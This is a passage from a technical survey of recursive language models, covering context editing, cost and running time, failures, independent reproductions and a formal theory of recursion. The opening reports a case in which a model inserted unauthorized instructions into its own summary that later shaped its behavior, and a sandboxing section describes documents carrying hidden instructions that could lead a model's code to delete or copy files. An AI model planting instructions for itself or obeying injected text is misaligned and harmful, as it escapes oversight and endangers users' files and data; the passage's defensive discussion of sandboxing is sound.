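Editing can also save computing power. On ten programming tasks lasting up to 12 hours each, the CLM with Qwen3.6-27B scored 44.6 to the summarizing agent's 42.3 and used less than half as much compute. But editing also carries a security risk, because a model that can rewrite its context may copy a malicious instruction from one version to the next. Shao and colleagues cite a case reported by OpenAI in which a model inserted unauthorized instructions into its own summary and these later affected its behavior.

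### How well current models manage their context

Not every model makes good use of this freedom. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) gave four recent models a more limited tool, which replaces part of the history with a summary and keeps the original in an archive. The researchers compared this with automatic compaction on 90 questions about US federal finances, which the models had to answer from a large collection of documents.

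With a limit of 32,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% under automatic compaction and 56% when it could decide what to summarize. The archive may explain part of the improvement, because a summary does less damage if the model can look up what the summary left out. GPT-6.1 Sol went back to the archived text after 19% of its summaries. The Chinese model Kimi K3 improved only from 41% to 43% at the same limit, but it read 41% fewer tokens.

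Claude Opus 5.5 used the tool to edit its context in just 4% of tasks. This was at least partly because the prompt told the models to consider summarizing only when the context window was 85% full. When Devoto and colleagues removed that advice, Opus began to summarize regularly and very early.

The gains shrank as the limit rose, and 32,000 tokens is far less than the million-token windows of late 2026. Devoto and colleagues chose small limits to imitate much longer jobs, which is sensible but doesn't replace testing those jobs directly. They didn't include an RLM, so their results don't show whether editing the history works better than keeping the documents in a variable.

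*PRO-LONG* (2026) takes an approach closer to an RLM's. It gives a coding agent a log of its past actions, which the agent uses as memory and works on with code. *PRO-LONG* tests this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to learn by playing. The agent scored within two to four points of the strongest earlier system, or better, while using between a sixth and a quarter as many tokens. The long text stored externally is the agent's own history, which an RLM normally leaves in the context window.

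## Cost, running time and failures

An RLM can cost less than a plain model call or many times more, because the root model decides during the run how much of the text to read and how often.

### What a question costs

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures for the average cost per question in dollars, with the RLM at depth 1. The number after ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs vary around the average.

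| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.13 ± 0.07 | did not fit | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| GPT-5, compaction | 1.31 ± 1.46 | 0.57 ± 0.10 | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.09 |
| GPT-5, RLM | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 1.22 | 0.43 ± 0.85 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 0.13 ± 0.08 | did not fit | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen3-Coder, compaction | 1.26 ± 1.50 | 8.98 ± 2.12 | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.00 |
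| Qwen3-Coder, RLM | 0.92 ± 1.23 | 0.84 ± 0.63 | 0.61 ± 0.49 | 1.02 ± 0.52 |

The paper's abstract describes the cost of RLMs as comparable to other methods. This is roughly true with GPT-5, where the RLM cost three times as much as a plain call on OOLONG and twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs. With Qwen3-Coder, the RLM cost ten times as much on OOLONG and twenty times as much on OOLONG-Pairs. Qwen3-Coder made far more sub-calls on OOLONG, and they went to Qwen3-Coder itself instead of a cheaper model.

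Compaction's cost depends mostly on which model writes the summaries. On BrowseComp-Plus, compaction cost $0.57 per question when GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries and $8.98 when Qwen3-Coder wrote its own, which was almost eleven times the cost of the RLM.

Sub-calls can be poor value when a keyword search finds most of what the model needs. On BrowseComp-Plus, the RLM with GPT-5 scored 88.0 without sub-calls at $0.44 per question and 91.3 with them at $0.99. Over 100 questions, sub-calls would cost an extra $55 and produce about three more correct answers, or about $17 each.

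Deeper recursion did not always cost more. On BrowseComp-Plus, the average cost at depth 2 was $0.55, well below the average at depth 1. On OOLONG, the average fell from $1.10 ± $3.25 at depth 2 to $0.51 at depth 3. These swings suggest that a few very expensive runs raised some of the averages. With 50 tasks, a single run costing $20 adds $0.40 to the average.

### Why the median run is cheap and the average is not

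Zhang and colleagues found that the median RLM run with GPT-5 cost less than the median plain call, although the average cost was higher. Both this gap and the large standard deviations suggest that a few very expensive runs raised the average. On OOLONG, for example, the standard deviation was twice the average, and costs can't fall below zero, so a few runs must have cost far more than the average.

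If nine runs cost $0.10 each and a tenth costs $3.00, the average is $0.39 and the standard deviation is about $0.87, close to the real figures for OOLONG. The median is $0.10, less than the $0.14 for a plain call.

An ordinary RLM run can be this cheap because it can skip irrelevant text and send much of the rest to GPT-5-mini, while a plain call is charged at GPT-5's price for every input token. Reading all 131,000 tokens of an OOLONG input once with GPT-5-mini costs about three cents, plus the output. The expensive runs are mostly ones in which the model has trouble finding an answer and keeps trying. A single question will probably cost close to the median, but the total for 10,000 questions like OOLONG's depends on the average, which puts it at $4,300 instead of the $1,400 calculated from the median.

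### The saving against reading everything

Zhang and colleagues compare the RLM's cost of $0.99 on BrowseComp-Plus with an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read the full 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5-mini can't accept an input that long, so they extrapolated from its price of $0.25 per million tokens. The estimate excludes the cost of writing an answer.

The comparison is conservative in one respect, because it uses GPT-5-mini rather than the more expensive GPT-5. Plain GPT-5 cost $0.14 on OOLONG inputs of 131,000 tokens, or just over $1 per million tokens with output included. At that rate, reading the BrowseComp-Plus documents would cost about $6 to $12.

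But compaction did work through the documents, and with GPT-5-nano it cost $0.57, less than the RLM. The RLM was more accurate, scoring 91.3 to compaction's 70.5. The paper gives no costs for OpenCode, which scored highest on this test, so we can't tell whether the RLM was cheaper than OpenCode.

### Prices with a newer model

The RLM looks much worse in the cost measurements that Pham and colleagues made with GPT-5.6-sol. Their comparison includes mini-swe-agent, a minimal coding agent that works with files and shell commands.

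| Task | GPT-5.6-sol alone | RLM | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OOLONG | 64%, $0.69 | 78%, $3.70 | 86%, $0.22 |
| LongBench-v2 | 62%, $0.53 | 62%, $0.64 | 68%, $0.19 |
| Contradictory memos | 44%, $1.17 | 92%, $7.23 | 100%, $0.58 |
| Equivalent programs | 44%, $0.78 | 2%, $7.86 | 42%, $1.34 |
| Average of the four new tasks | 60%, $0.82 | 53.5%, $4.30 | 68%, $0.82 |

The RLM gained 14 points on OOLONG but cost more than five times as much as a plain call. The coding agent did better than the RLM at a seventeenth of the price. On the memos, mini-swe-agent collected the facts in a table and wrote one local script to check every claim against it. The RLM relied on sub-calls instead and cost twelve times as much.

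Pham and colleagues used the same underlying model for every system, so the RLM presumably didn't have the cheap sub-call model that held its costs down in the MIT experiments. That would explain some of the gap, but not the results on the equivalent programs, where the RLM cost ten times as much as a plain call and got almost everything wrong. The worst case was Kimi-K2.6, which as an RLM cost $16.30 per question on the memos and never found the full set.

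### Why runs take so long

In the MIT experiments, the code waited for the reply to each sub-call before sending the next one. In the Qwen3-Coder run on the pair question, eight sub-calls took 77 seconds, or nearly ten seconds each. At that speed, 1,000 calls would take more than two and a half hours. Sending 50 at a time would cut that to a little over three minutes.

Zhang and colleagues found that running times varied widely and that the slowest 5% of runs took extremely long, mainly because sub-calls ran one after another. They caution that the times also depend on the machine and on how quickly the model provider responds. The official library, described on the page *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, now has batched versions of both `llm_query` and `rlm_query`, and a setting that limits how many sub-calls run at once.

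Parallel calls shorten the wait but don't reduce the number of tokens. They work only when no call needs another's result. A loop that reads a novel section by section and passes its notes on to the next call has to run in order, as do the root model's own turns.

A parallel function doesn't by itself make an RLM fast. In *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*, the AI company Prime Intellect (2026) described tests of its own RLM, which had a parallel function called `llm_batch`. The RLM was considerably slower than the plain model on every task. GPT-5-mini didn't always use the parallel function, and when it did, the provider sometimes limited the speed. On tasks with a short answer, the RLM also lost time writing code, whereas the plain model needed to write only a few tokens.

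### Failures the developers report

Zhang and colleagues list things that didn't work, though some of the evidence comes from small samples. One was using the same system prompt for every model. They wrote the prompt for GPT-5, and Qwen3-Coder needed an extra warning against making thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks. Even with the warning, Qwen3-Coder made 382 sub-calls in one run to compare two categories, and the run cost $0.38. A third version of the prompt, for the small Qwen3-8B, inconsistently equates 32,000 tokens with about 100,000 characters in one place and 24,000 in another.

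Prime Intellect saw the same sensitivity. On web research questions, its RLM with GPT-5-mini did worse than the plain model until the prompt included advice to split the question among sub-calls. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, almost doubled its plain score as an RLM without the advice, but fell to just over half that score with it, because it stopped making many sub-calls.

Models that are weak at coding also do poorly, because the root model has to write working Python to read the input. A model like Qwen3-8B may fail before it starts on the question. Special training reduces this problem.

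Reasoning models can run out of output tokens because the long chains of thought they write before answering count toward each call's output limit. This happened in several runs with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger reasoning model. Its score on OOLONG still improved from 30% to 38%, a smaller gain than the 12 points for the two main models.

Models also misuse the `FINAL` and `FINAL_VAR` tags in ways other than submitting a plan as the answer. In a large set of Qwen3-Coder runs that the MIT team collected for training, 16% of turns used `FINAL` wrongly and 13% used `FINAL_VAR` wrongly. Prime Intellect replaced the tags with a Python variable that holds the answer and a marker for whether it is ready. The model can revise the answer repeatedly, and the run ends only when its code sets the marker to true. *RVLM* (2026), a version for images, adds a simpler safeguard. If the model has stored a finished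 report but omits the tag, the scaffold returns the stored report.

### Independent reproductions

The closest reproduction comes from Apple. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, reran the RLM with the same models on three of the MIT team's tests. Each cell gives the MIT score first and Apple's second.

| Root model | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
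|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, with sub-calls | 62.0 / 59.5 | 91.3 / 86.0 | 56.0 / 53.0 |
| GPT-5, no sub-calls | 58.0 / 65.2 | 88.0 / 89.7 | 36.0 / 50.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, with sub-calls | 56.0 / 59.8 | 44.7 / 37.1 | 48.0 / 45.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, no sub-calls | 66.0 / 53.8 | 46.0 / 36.3 | 43.5 / 39.1 |

Apple's experiments reproduced the main results, with all scores using sub-calls within eight points of the originals, but not the effect of sub-calls. With GPT-5 on OOLONG, sub-calls added 20 points in MIT's experiments and 2.5 in Apple's, and on the other two tests GPT-5 did better without them. With Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA, sub-calls lowered the score in MIT's experiments and raised it in Apple's.

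Small samples could account for some of these reversals, and Apple also used GPT-5-mini to grade the answers. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main reason RLMs work. Both sets of results support that for finding facts in a huge collection. The value of sub-calls on OOLONG is uncertain, because the two groups' scores for the same system without sub-calls differ by 14.5 points. Apple reproduced only the RLM results and took the scores for plain models and compaction from the MIT paper.

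Daren Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* is the reproduction that most directly tests deeper recursion. Wang ran 20 samples per condition, once each.

| Model and test | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The clearest finding is that the method increases running time. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds on its own, 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. At depth 2, Kimi K2 took up to 545.5 seconds (about nine minutes) per question to find a number that it always found when it read the text directly.

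The evidence that a second level of recursion lowers accuracy is weaker. With 20 samples, each question is worth five percentage points, so the losses from depth 1 to depth 2 are three questions at most. DeepSeek's rise from zero on OOLONG is also misleading. According to the paper's appendix, the plain model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format.

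Wang's texts were probably also very short. The inputs could have between 1,024 and 65,536 tokens, but the test used the first 20 inputs, and Prime Intellect notes that the OOLONG data is sorted by size. Its own team sampled at random for that reason. In one of Wang's logged runs, the model counts four abbreviations and three entities, so the list can't have been long. RLMs also did worse than plain GPT-5 on short inputs in the MIT experiments, and Kimi K2's large losses fit that pattern.

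The logs are still useful for the kinds of failure they record. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Kimi K2 spent 20 minutes on one question and then returned a `print` statement as its answer. Some failures were caused by the software. The library couldn't interpret the tags that Kimi K2 puts around its reasoning, so all of Kimi K2's RLM runs failed until Wang removed the tags.

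In Prime Intellect's tests of GPT-5-mini, which used 50 prompts each, the RLM did much better than the plain model on OOLONG's real transcripts but worse on the synthetic lists, the type used in the MIT experiments. When the lists came with their labels, the RLM counted the labels with code, made no sub-calls and scored perfectly at any length. It also did worse than the plain model on mathematics problems, even though both had the same Python tools.

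### Choosing among several runs

The outcome depends heavily on the plan the model chooses, so Alizadeh and colleagues run the same question eight times and select one result. Their method, SRLM, first keeps the runs that gave the most common answer, then favors those that were short and in which the model reported high confidence at each step. As the paper defines the method, the runs kept in the first step already agree, so confidence and length should affect the final answer only when two answers tie for most common.

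SRLM raised GPT-5's OOLONG score from 53.0 to 65.5 and Qwen3-Coder's BrowseComp-Plus score from 37.1 to 59.7. Alizadeh and colleagues gave SRLM and RLM the same time limit, but SRLM runs eight attempts in parallel, which saves time but not money. If each attempt costs as much as an ordinary RLM run, SRLM costs about eight times as much.

*Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) runs a series of fresh root models, giving each one the saved results of the one before. With GPT-5-mini on OOLONG's transcripts, this scored 38% at $0.44 per task, while the regular model scored 14% at $0.14. The cost per correct answer was similar, at $1.16 for the chained method and $1.00 for the regular model.

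### Fixed operations instead of free-form code

Other researchers have tried to prevent bad plans by taking planning away from the model. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the root model's code with a small set of tested operations, such as SPLIT, MAP, FILTER and REDUCE. Their system, λ-RLM, still stores the input in a Python session. The model gets the first 500 characters and picks the type of task from a menu of six, including searching, classifying and comparing pairs. Ordinary software then divides the text, sends each piece to the model and combines the replies.

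This makes the number of calls known in advance. If the input has n tokens, a single call may receive at most τ tokens and each split makes k pieces, the total is

N = kᵈ + 1, where d = ⌈logₖ(n/τ)⌉

Here d is the number of rounds of splitting, and the extra call picks the task type. If each call can take 32,000 tokens and every split is in half, a million-token input needs five rounds, which produce 32 pieces and take 33 calls in total. The splitting can't go on forever, because every split makes the pieces smaller.

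Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with an ordinary RLM on nine open models and four tests. λ-RLM scored higher in 29 of 36 comparisons and ran about four times as fast on average. The smallest models gained most, which makes sense if their main weakness is writing code. Among the strongest models, each method won six of twelve comparisons. The ordinary RLM's free-form code did best on CodeQA, where a good programmer can divide a project by its functions or reread a file, and λ-RLM's menu has no operation for that.

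These numbers need independent confirmation. Several scores listed for Qwen3-235B, including its OOLONG scores of 44.0 alone and 56.5 as an RLM, are identical to the MIT team's earlier figures for GPT-5. The MIT paper's OOLONG scores for Qwen3-235B are 30 and 38. Also, λ-RLM as described sends any input that fits in the context window straight to the model. Most of the inputs should have fit in the larger models' windows, so λ-RLM should have scored about the same as the plain model on them, but its reported scores are far higher.

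Less drastic designs leave the model some freedom. *LCM* (2026) gives the model a single operation, `llm_map`, which takes a file, an instruction and the required output format. The software runs the loop, 16 calls at a time in the paper's example, so the model can't write a faulty loop or one that runs the calls one by one. In *LACUNA* (2026), the model still writes the control code, but a compiler checks it before it runs and returns any errors so the model can try again. The compiler also restricts which capabilities the code may use.

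### Limits for the user to set

Anyone who runs an ordinary RLM has to add such restrictions from outside. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sub-call costs can rise sharply, but they leave the problem to future work.

A limit on turns is not enough to control cost, because one turn can contain a loop with 10,000 sub-calls. *RVLM* stops a run that has passed its recommended length after two unproductive turns in a row, but it counts any turn with a sub-call as productive. A limit on depth helps more. If every RLM makes 100 calls, a depth limit of 1 allows 100 calls in total, and a limit of 2 allows 10,100. The surest protection is a single spending cap for all levels combined.

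*Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of 63 cases in which AI agents overran their budgets, shows why the cap should apply to each request to the model provider. In one test, a model kept producing malformed tool requests. The agent software retried until it gave up, and all ten runs failed before the limit on steps could take effect. A cap at the provider's interface counts every attempt, including failed ones.

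Timeouts limit how long the slowest runs last, but a short timeout also discourages sub-calls. Prime Intellect allowed 120 seconds per block of code, enough for only about twelve sequential calls at ten seconds each. Apple allowed 600 seconds per step and 30 steps, so a run could last five hours. Stopping a run early loses its answer, though the loss may be small if the model was stuck. In the example of ten runs, stopping the $3.00 run at $1.00 would cut the average cost from $0.39 to $0.19.

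The code also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the user's files or passwords. *CodeSentinel* (2026) describes how outside code given to coding tools may contain hidden instructions that a model treats as commands. A document in an RLM's input can contain such instructions too. Storing the document in a variable doesn't remove the danger, because the root model might print the passage or a sub-call might repeat it in its reply. The root model could then follow the instructions and write code that deletes or copies files.

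The official library doesn't use a sandbox by default, so the user has to choose one. With its Docker option, the session runs in a container, and a small program outside the container passes on the model calls. A sandbox limits the damage, but a hostile passage can still cause a sub-call to return something false. If the code has open access to the internet, the passage can also cause it to leak the input. For confidential documents, the sandbox should therefore block every connection except the one for model calls.

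## Recursion for hard reasoning, and what theory says

A one-page puzzle can take dozens of steps to solve, most of which depend on earlier results. Language models usually work through such problems in a chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. This chain fills the context window just as a long document does, and the model can lose track of its own results. Zhang and colleagues argue that RLMs help here too, because a sub-call can solve one part of the problem without seeing the rest.

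### Results on LongCoT-mini

The evidence comes from LongCoT-mini, a version of a benchmark that Motwani and colleagues released in 2026. Each problem links several sub-problems, with the answer to one forming part of the question in another, so an early mistake can make all the later answers wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve a problem with 20 dependent steps without a mistake in only about 36% of its attempts (0.95²⁰).

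The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The hints are instructions on how to split up a problem.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | RLM | RLM, with hints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Math | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
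| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the RLM beats plain GPT-5.2 by 12 points overall, but it does worse in math and computer science. Chess rose from 36.6 to 93.0 and logic from 53.6 to 86.7, while math fell from 26.0 to 5.6 and computer science from 40.4 to 11.0.

Zhang and colleagues credit the REPL for the overall gain. That makes sense for chess and logic puzzles, which have exact rules, because a short Python program can try moves or combinations far more reliably than a chain of thought. The losses are harder to explain. The hints include a warning that an attempt to "just think harder in the REPL" scores about 0%, which suggests that the root model often tried to solve the whole problem itself and made little use of sub-calls.

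### The hinted procedure

The hints tell the root model to organize the work and leave the solving to sub-calls. It sends these out in parallel with the function `llm_batch`. The procedure is:

1. A sub-call reads the full problem and lists its sub-problems, copying their wording exactly. For each one, it notes which other answers are needed first. It doesn't solve anything.
2. The root model's code finds every sub-problem whose required answers are already available and sends them all out in one batch. Each request contains only the sub-problem and the values it needs.
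3. The root model checks each answer, either by asking again in different words or by testing whether the size, sign and units are plausible. If the check fails, it sends that sub-problem out again with the reason.
4. The code stores the verified answers and returns to step 2 until nothing is left.
5. The code assembles the final answer from the stored values, without recalculating anything.

The list from step 1 is a graph, with sub-problems as the nodes and dependencies as the arrows between them. Suppose a problem asks for the number of primes below 30, the number of diagonals in a hexagon, and the remainder when 2 to the power of the first answer is divided by the second. The first two parts don't depend on each other, so they form one layer, and the code sends them out together. The answers are 10 and 9. The third part depends on both answers, so it forms the next layer. Its sub-call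 receives only the question "What is the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 9?" and returns 7.

Some of the benchmark's problems are circular, with two parts that each depend on the other's answer. The hints for these are to guess one value, work through the rest, and check whether the result fits the guess. If it doesn't, a sub-call proposes a better guess.

Checking matters because errors compound. If checking raised the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99%, the chance of getting 20 steps in a row right would rise from 36% to 82%. But checking also requires more calls, and the results table lists solve rates, not costs.

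Under the hints, the root model isn't supposed to do any math, and it should stop if it starts writing code that searches, simulates or tries every possibility. With these instructions, the math score recovered from 5.6 to 32.0 and the computer science score from 11.0 to 46.0, both above the plain model's scores without hints.

### Is the comparison fair?

People wrote the hints specifically for this benchmark. Unlike the general system prompt in the main experiments, the hints list the kinds of math in the problems, explain how to handle circular ones, and warn against an approach that had evidently failed before. The score of 65.6 therefore shows what GPT-5.2 can do once somebody has worked out a good method for it. The score of 50.6 without hints is a better estimate of how an RLM would perform on a new kind of problem.

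The plain model also had no code session. About four fifths of the hinted RLM's gain comes from logic and chess, the two subjects where ordinary programs are most useful. A fairer comparison would be GPT-5.2 with Python but without sub-calls, like the depth 0 version in the long-input experiments. The table has no such column, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recursion rather than from running code.

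Zhang and colleagues gave the plain model an adapted version of the hints, without the details about sub-calls, and its overall score dropped from 38.7 to 28.6. They conclude that the model can't carry out the plan in a single chain of thought and gets confused without a way to isolate the sub-problems. But the adapted hints still came from a procedure designed for an RLM, and a prompt designed for the plain model might have helped it. In math, the adapted hints raised its score to 37.0, five points above the hinted RLM. If the plain model could use the hints only in math, its average would be 40.9, still almost 25 points behind the hinted RLM, so the adapted hints' poor results elsewhere don't account for the RLM's advantage.

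Zhang and Khattab argue in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, a blog post on the same benchmark, that people underestimate language models, which are held back by how we use them. The math scores support this to some extent, since the same model in the same kind of scaffold went from 5.6 to 32.0 with better instructions. But those instructions came from the researchers. Without them, the RLM was free to split up the math problems in the same way, but it evidently didn't do it well enough.

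### A test on taxes and baggage fees

An outside test of long reasoning had much worse results. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested models on applying written rules to the facts of a case, such as calculating someone's tax under a statute or an airline passenger's baggage fees. These tasks also involve dependent steps, because one rule often relies on a definition or exception elsewhere in the text.

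As an RLM, GPT-5.1 fell from 86.3% to 12.5% on the baggage questions and from 54.3% to 11.4% on the tax calculations. (The paper's text gives the starting tax score as 69.2%, but in its table that score belongs to a different agent.) On yes-or-no questions about tax law, the RLM scored 68.3, close to the plain model's 70.0. Qwen3-Coder improved on those questions as an RLM, from 59.1 to 69.7, but it also got worse at calculations.

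Dou and colleagues used a restrictive setup, running DSPy's version of the RLM with at most 10 turns and 50 sub-calls, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off. But the plain model also had its reasoning off, and it did well. Looking up the rules wasn't the problem either, because a command-line agent with the rules in a file scored 88.9% on baggage and 69.2% on taxes. The RLM may have sent sub-calls a rule without its exceptions, or run out of turns. Whatever the cause, a scaffold that helps with chess puzzles can make a model fail a calculation it usually gets right without the scaffold.

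### A formal model of recursion

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study mathematically what a model with a limited context window could compute, in principle, if it could call itself. Their paper, *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, was written by researchers at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. It appeared in March 2026 and was part of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

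Their recursive model is a language model with two special operations, "call" and "return". The model uses them by writing a sub-problem or an answer between a pair of reserved tokens. The software keeps a stack of contexts, and the model sees only the one on top:

- When the model writes a call, the software pauses the current context and puts a new one on top of it, containing only the sub-problem.
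- When the model writes a return, the software deletes the top context and adds the answer to the end of the one below. The reasoning that led to the answer disappears.

A sub-problem can make calls of its own, so the stack can grow to any height. Yang and colleagues distinguish local space, the length of the longest single context, from global space, the length of the whole stack. Only the local space has to fit in the context window, since the paused contexts can stay in ordinary storage.

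One of the puzzles in their paper shows how this works. Several scientists are deciding whether to join a project, and four of the conditions concern Alice and Carol:

1. Alice joins or Carol doesn't.
2. Alice doesn't join or Carol does.
3. Alice joins or Carol joins.
4. Alice doesn't join or Carol doesn't.

The task is to say whether all the conditions can hold at once. The first context tries "Alice joins" and makes a call. The second adds "Carol joins" and makes another call. The third finds that condition 4 fails and returns "No". The second context then tries "Carol doesn't join", which breaks condition 2, so it gets another "No" and returns "No". The first context records only that "Alice joins" leads to "No". It then tries "Alice doesn't join", which also fails because condition 1 rules out Carol joining and condition 3 rules out her staying away, so the final answer is "No".

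This search goes through seven contexts, but the stack never holds more than three. With 15 people to decide about, a full search could take 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 contexts, with at most 16 on the stack. Each context contains only the puzzle, the choices so far and one or two short answers. A plain chain of thought would have to keep the record of the entire search in a single context.

### The theorems

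The main theorem extends this saving to every problem that a computer can solve. Let n be the length of the input and S(n) a limit on the length of any one context, with S(n) at least n. Then

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set that recursive models can solve using contexts of length proportional to S(n), with no limit on stack height or total tokens.

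The proof simulates a simple computer one step at a time. To find the machine's state after step 1,000, a context makes recursive calls that return its state after step 999 and the symbol it was reading then. Those calls make their own calls about step 998, and so on back to the start. Each context only has to hold the input, the step number, a position in the machine's memory and a few short answers. The step number for a computation of T steps takes about log₂ T binary digits, so the context length is n + O(log T), where n is the length of the input. For a billion steps, the step number takes 30 binary digits. A chain of thought that wrote one token per step would need a billion tokens.

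Yang and colleagues also compare recursion with methods that keep all the work in a single context, such as summarizing. The last column applies when the context limit is a polynomial in the input length, like n² or n³.

| Method | What it can solve with contexts of length S | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | Anything that takes S steps, and at most about S² | P |
| Summarizing in one context | Anything that needs memory of size S | PSPACE |
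| Recursion to a fixed depth | Anything that needs memory of size S | PSPACE |
| Recursion to any depth | Anything that takes up to 2^O(S) steps | EXPTIME |

Summarizing beats a plain chain of thought because it lets the model reuse space in its context. But everything a summarizing model keeps at any moment must fit into S tokens, so it can't do more than an ordinary computer with that much memory. Deep recursion gets around this limit because the paused contexts also hold information, and the stack of contexts can be exponentially tall. This advantage depends on counting only the active context as memory, not the paused ones.

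In their abstract, Yang and colleagues describe recursion as strictly more powerful than summarizing. This claim rests on the standard assumption that PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, a gap they later call "widely believed to be strict". They also prove that more elaborate agent systems, with several models and tools, can't do better than the simple call-and-return model under the same limits.

### What the experiments found

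Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on records of a standard algorithm solving puzzles like the one about Alice and Carol. They tested it on 100 new puzzles at each of three difficulty levels, where guessing would score 50%.

| Difficulty | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-235B | Recursive model, 3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 69.9 | 65.1 | 88.0 | 98 |
| Medium | 55.2 | 58.1 | 64.8 | 95 |
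| Hard | 48.8 | 52.9 | 51.4 | 64 |

The training puzzles were all easy or medium, so the 64% on hard ones is a sign that the model learned some of the method and didn't just memorize typical answers. With 100 puzzles, the standard error is about five points, so that score is clearly above chance, though far below the other two scores.

The conference abstract of *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* describes this as significantly outperforming frontier models. But those models date from 2024 and 2025 and had only a prompt, while the small model had trained on the solution method. An ordinary model fine-tuned on the same records without recursion would have been a better comparison. The puzzles also don't test recursion's advantage over summarizing, because a search like this needs little memory and a summarizing model could, in theory, do it too.

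The second experiment is better designed. Yang and colleagues trained three small models from scratch to work out which player wins from a given Go position on a 4×4 board. They chose Go because, on boards of any size, it is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME. The models were the same size and learned from the same searches, each written in a different format: one long chain of thought, a single context that drops finished work (a method called PENCIL), or calls and returns.

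| Measure | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole search correct, usual lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole search correct, longer than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct winner | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct winner, with a valid search | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The longest context was about 300 times shorter with recursion than with a chain of thought, in line with the theory. The total amount of text was not smaller, and on the longer searches the recursive version averaged 9,876 tokens, compared with 6,956 for the chain of thought. Recursion also helped much more with reproducing the search than with naming the winner, which all three models usually got right. A model can often guess the winner on such a small board, so the stricter measures are more informative. A follow-up paper,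 *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also found an advantage on longer searches, with the chain of thought collapsing on computations only somewhat longer than those in training.

### How this differs from MIT's system

The two systems share a name and the idea of separate contexts, but they solve different problems. MIT's system is mainly for inputs that don't fit in the window. The theorem requires a window at least as long as the input, and Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't shorten the text a call must read. Their model needs some other way to find an answer in a huge document. LongCoT-mini, which has short problems with long solutions, is closer to what the theory is about.

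Yang and colleagues' model writes out each call token by token and receives each answer in its context, whereas an RLM makes its calls from code and can keep the answers in variables.

Yang and colleagues class MIT's RLM with methods that allow only shallow recursion, which they say are no more powerful than summarizing. That claim is questionable for an RLM. Their proof limits everything a call stores while it runs, including its working memory, to a fixed length, but a Python session can hold millions of characters in variables outside the context window. If those variables count toward the limit, an RLM working on a long document exceeds it at once, and if they don't, the proof doesn't apply. In principle, Python code with enough memory can carry out any computation without sub-calls, so the theorem can't show how deep an RLM's recursion needs to be.

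It also reveals little about running time. The basic recursive model discards each answer after using it, so it may have to compute the same answer repeatedly. In the proof, the number of calls can grow as fast as 4ᵀ for a computation of T steps, or about a trillion calls for 20 steps. Storing answers for reuse avoids most of this repetition, and the hinted RLM does this with the dictionary from step 4.

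The theorem's main limitation is that it shows only that some network weights would carry out the procedure perfectly. It doesn't show that training will find those weights or that GPT-5.2 has them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer from one call can corrupt the calls above it. They reply, correctly, that a long chain of thought has the same weakness and that deleting a call's reasoning at least keeps its intermediate mistakes from reaching other calls, though a wrong final answer is still passed on.

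Real models can also waste the extra depth. In one run from *Think, But Don't Overthink*, the outside reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2, the model had two levels of calls and was asked whether one category of question was more common than another. It spent more than 12 minutes writing step-by-step essays and launching new calls to check answers it already had, then didn't give its answer in the required format.

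## Training models to work this way

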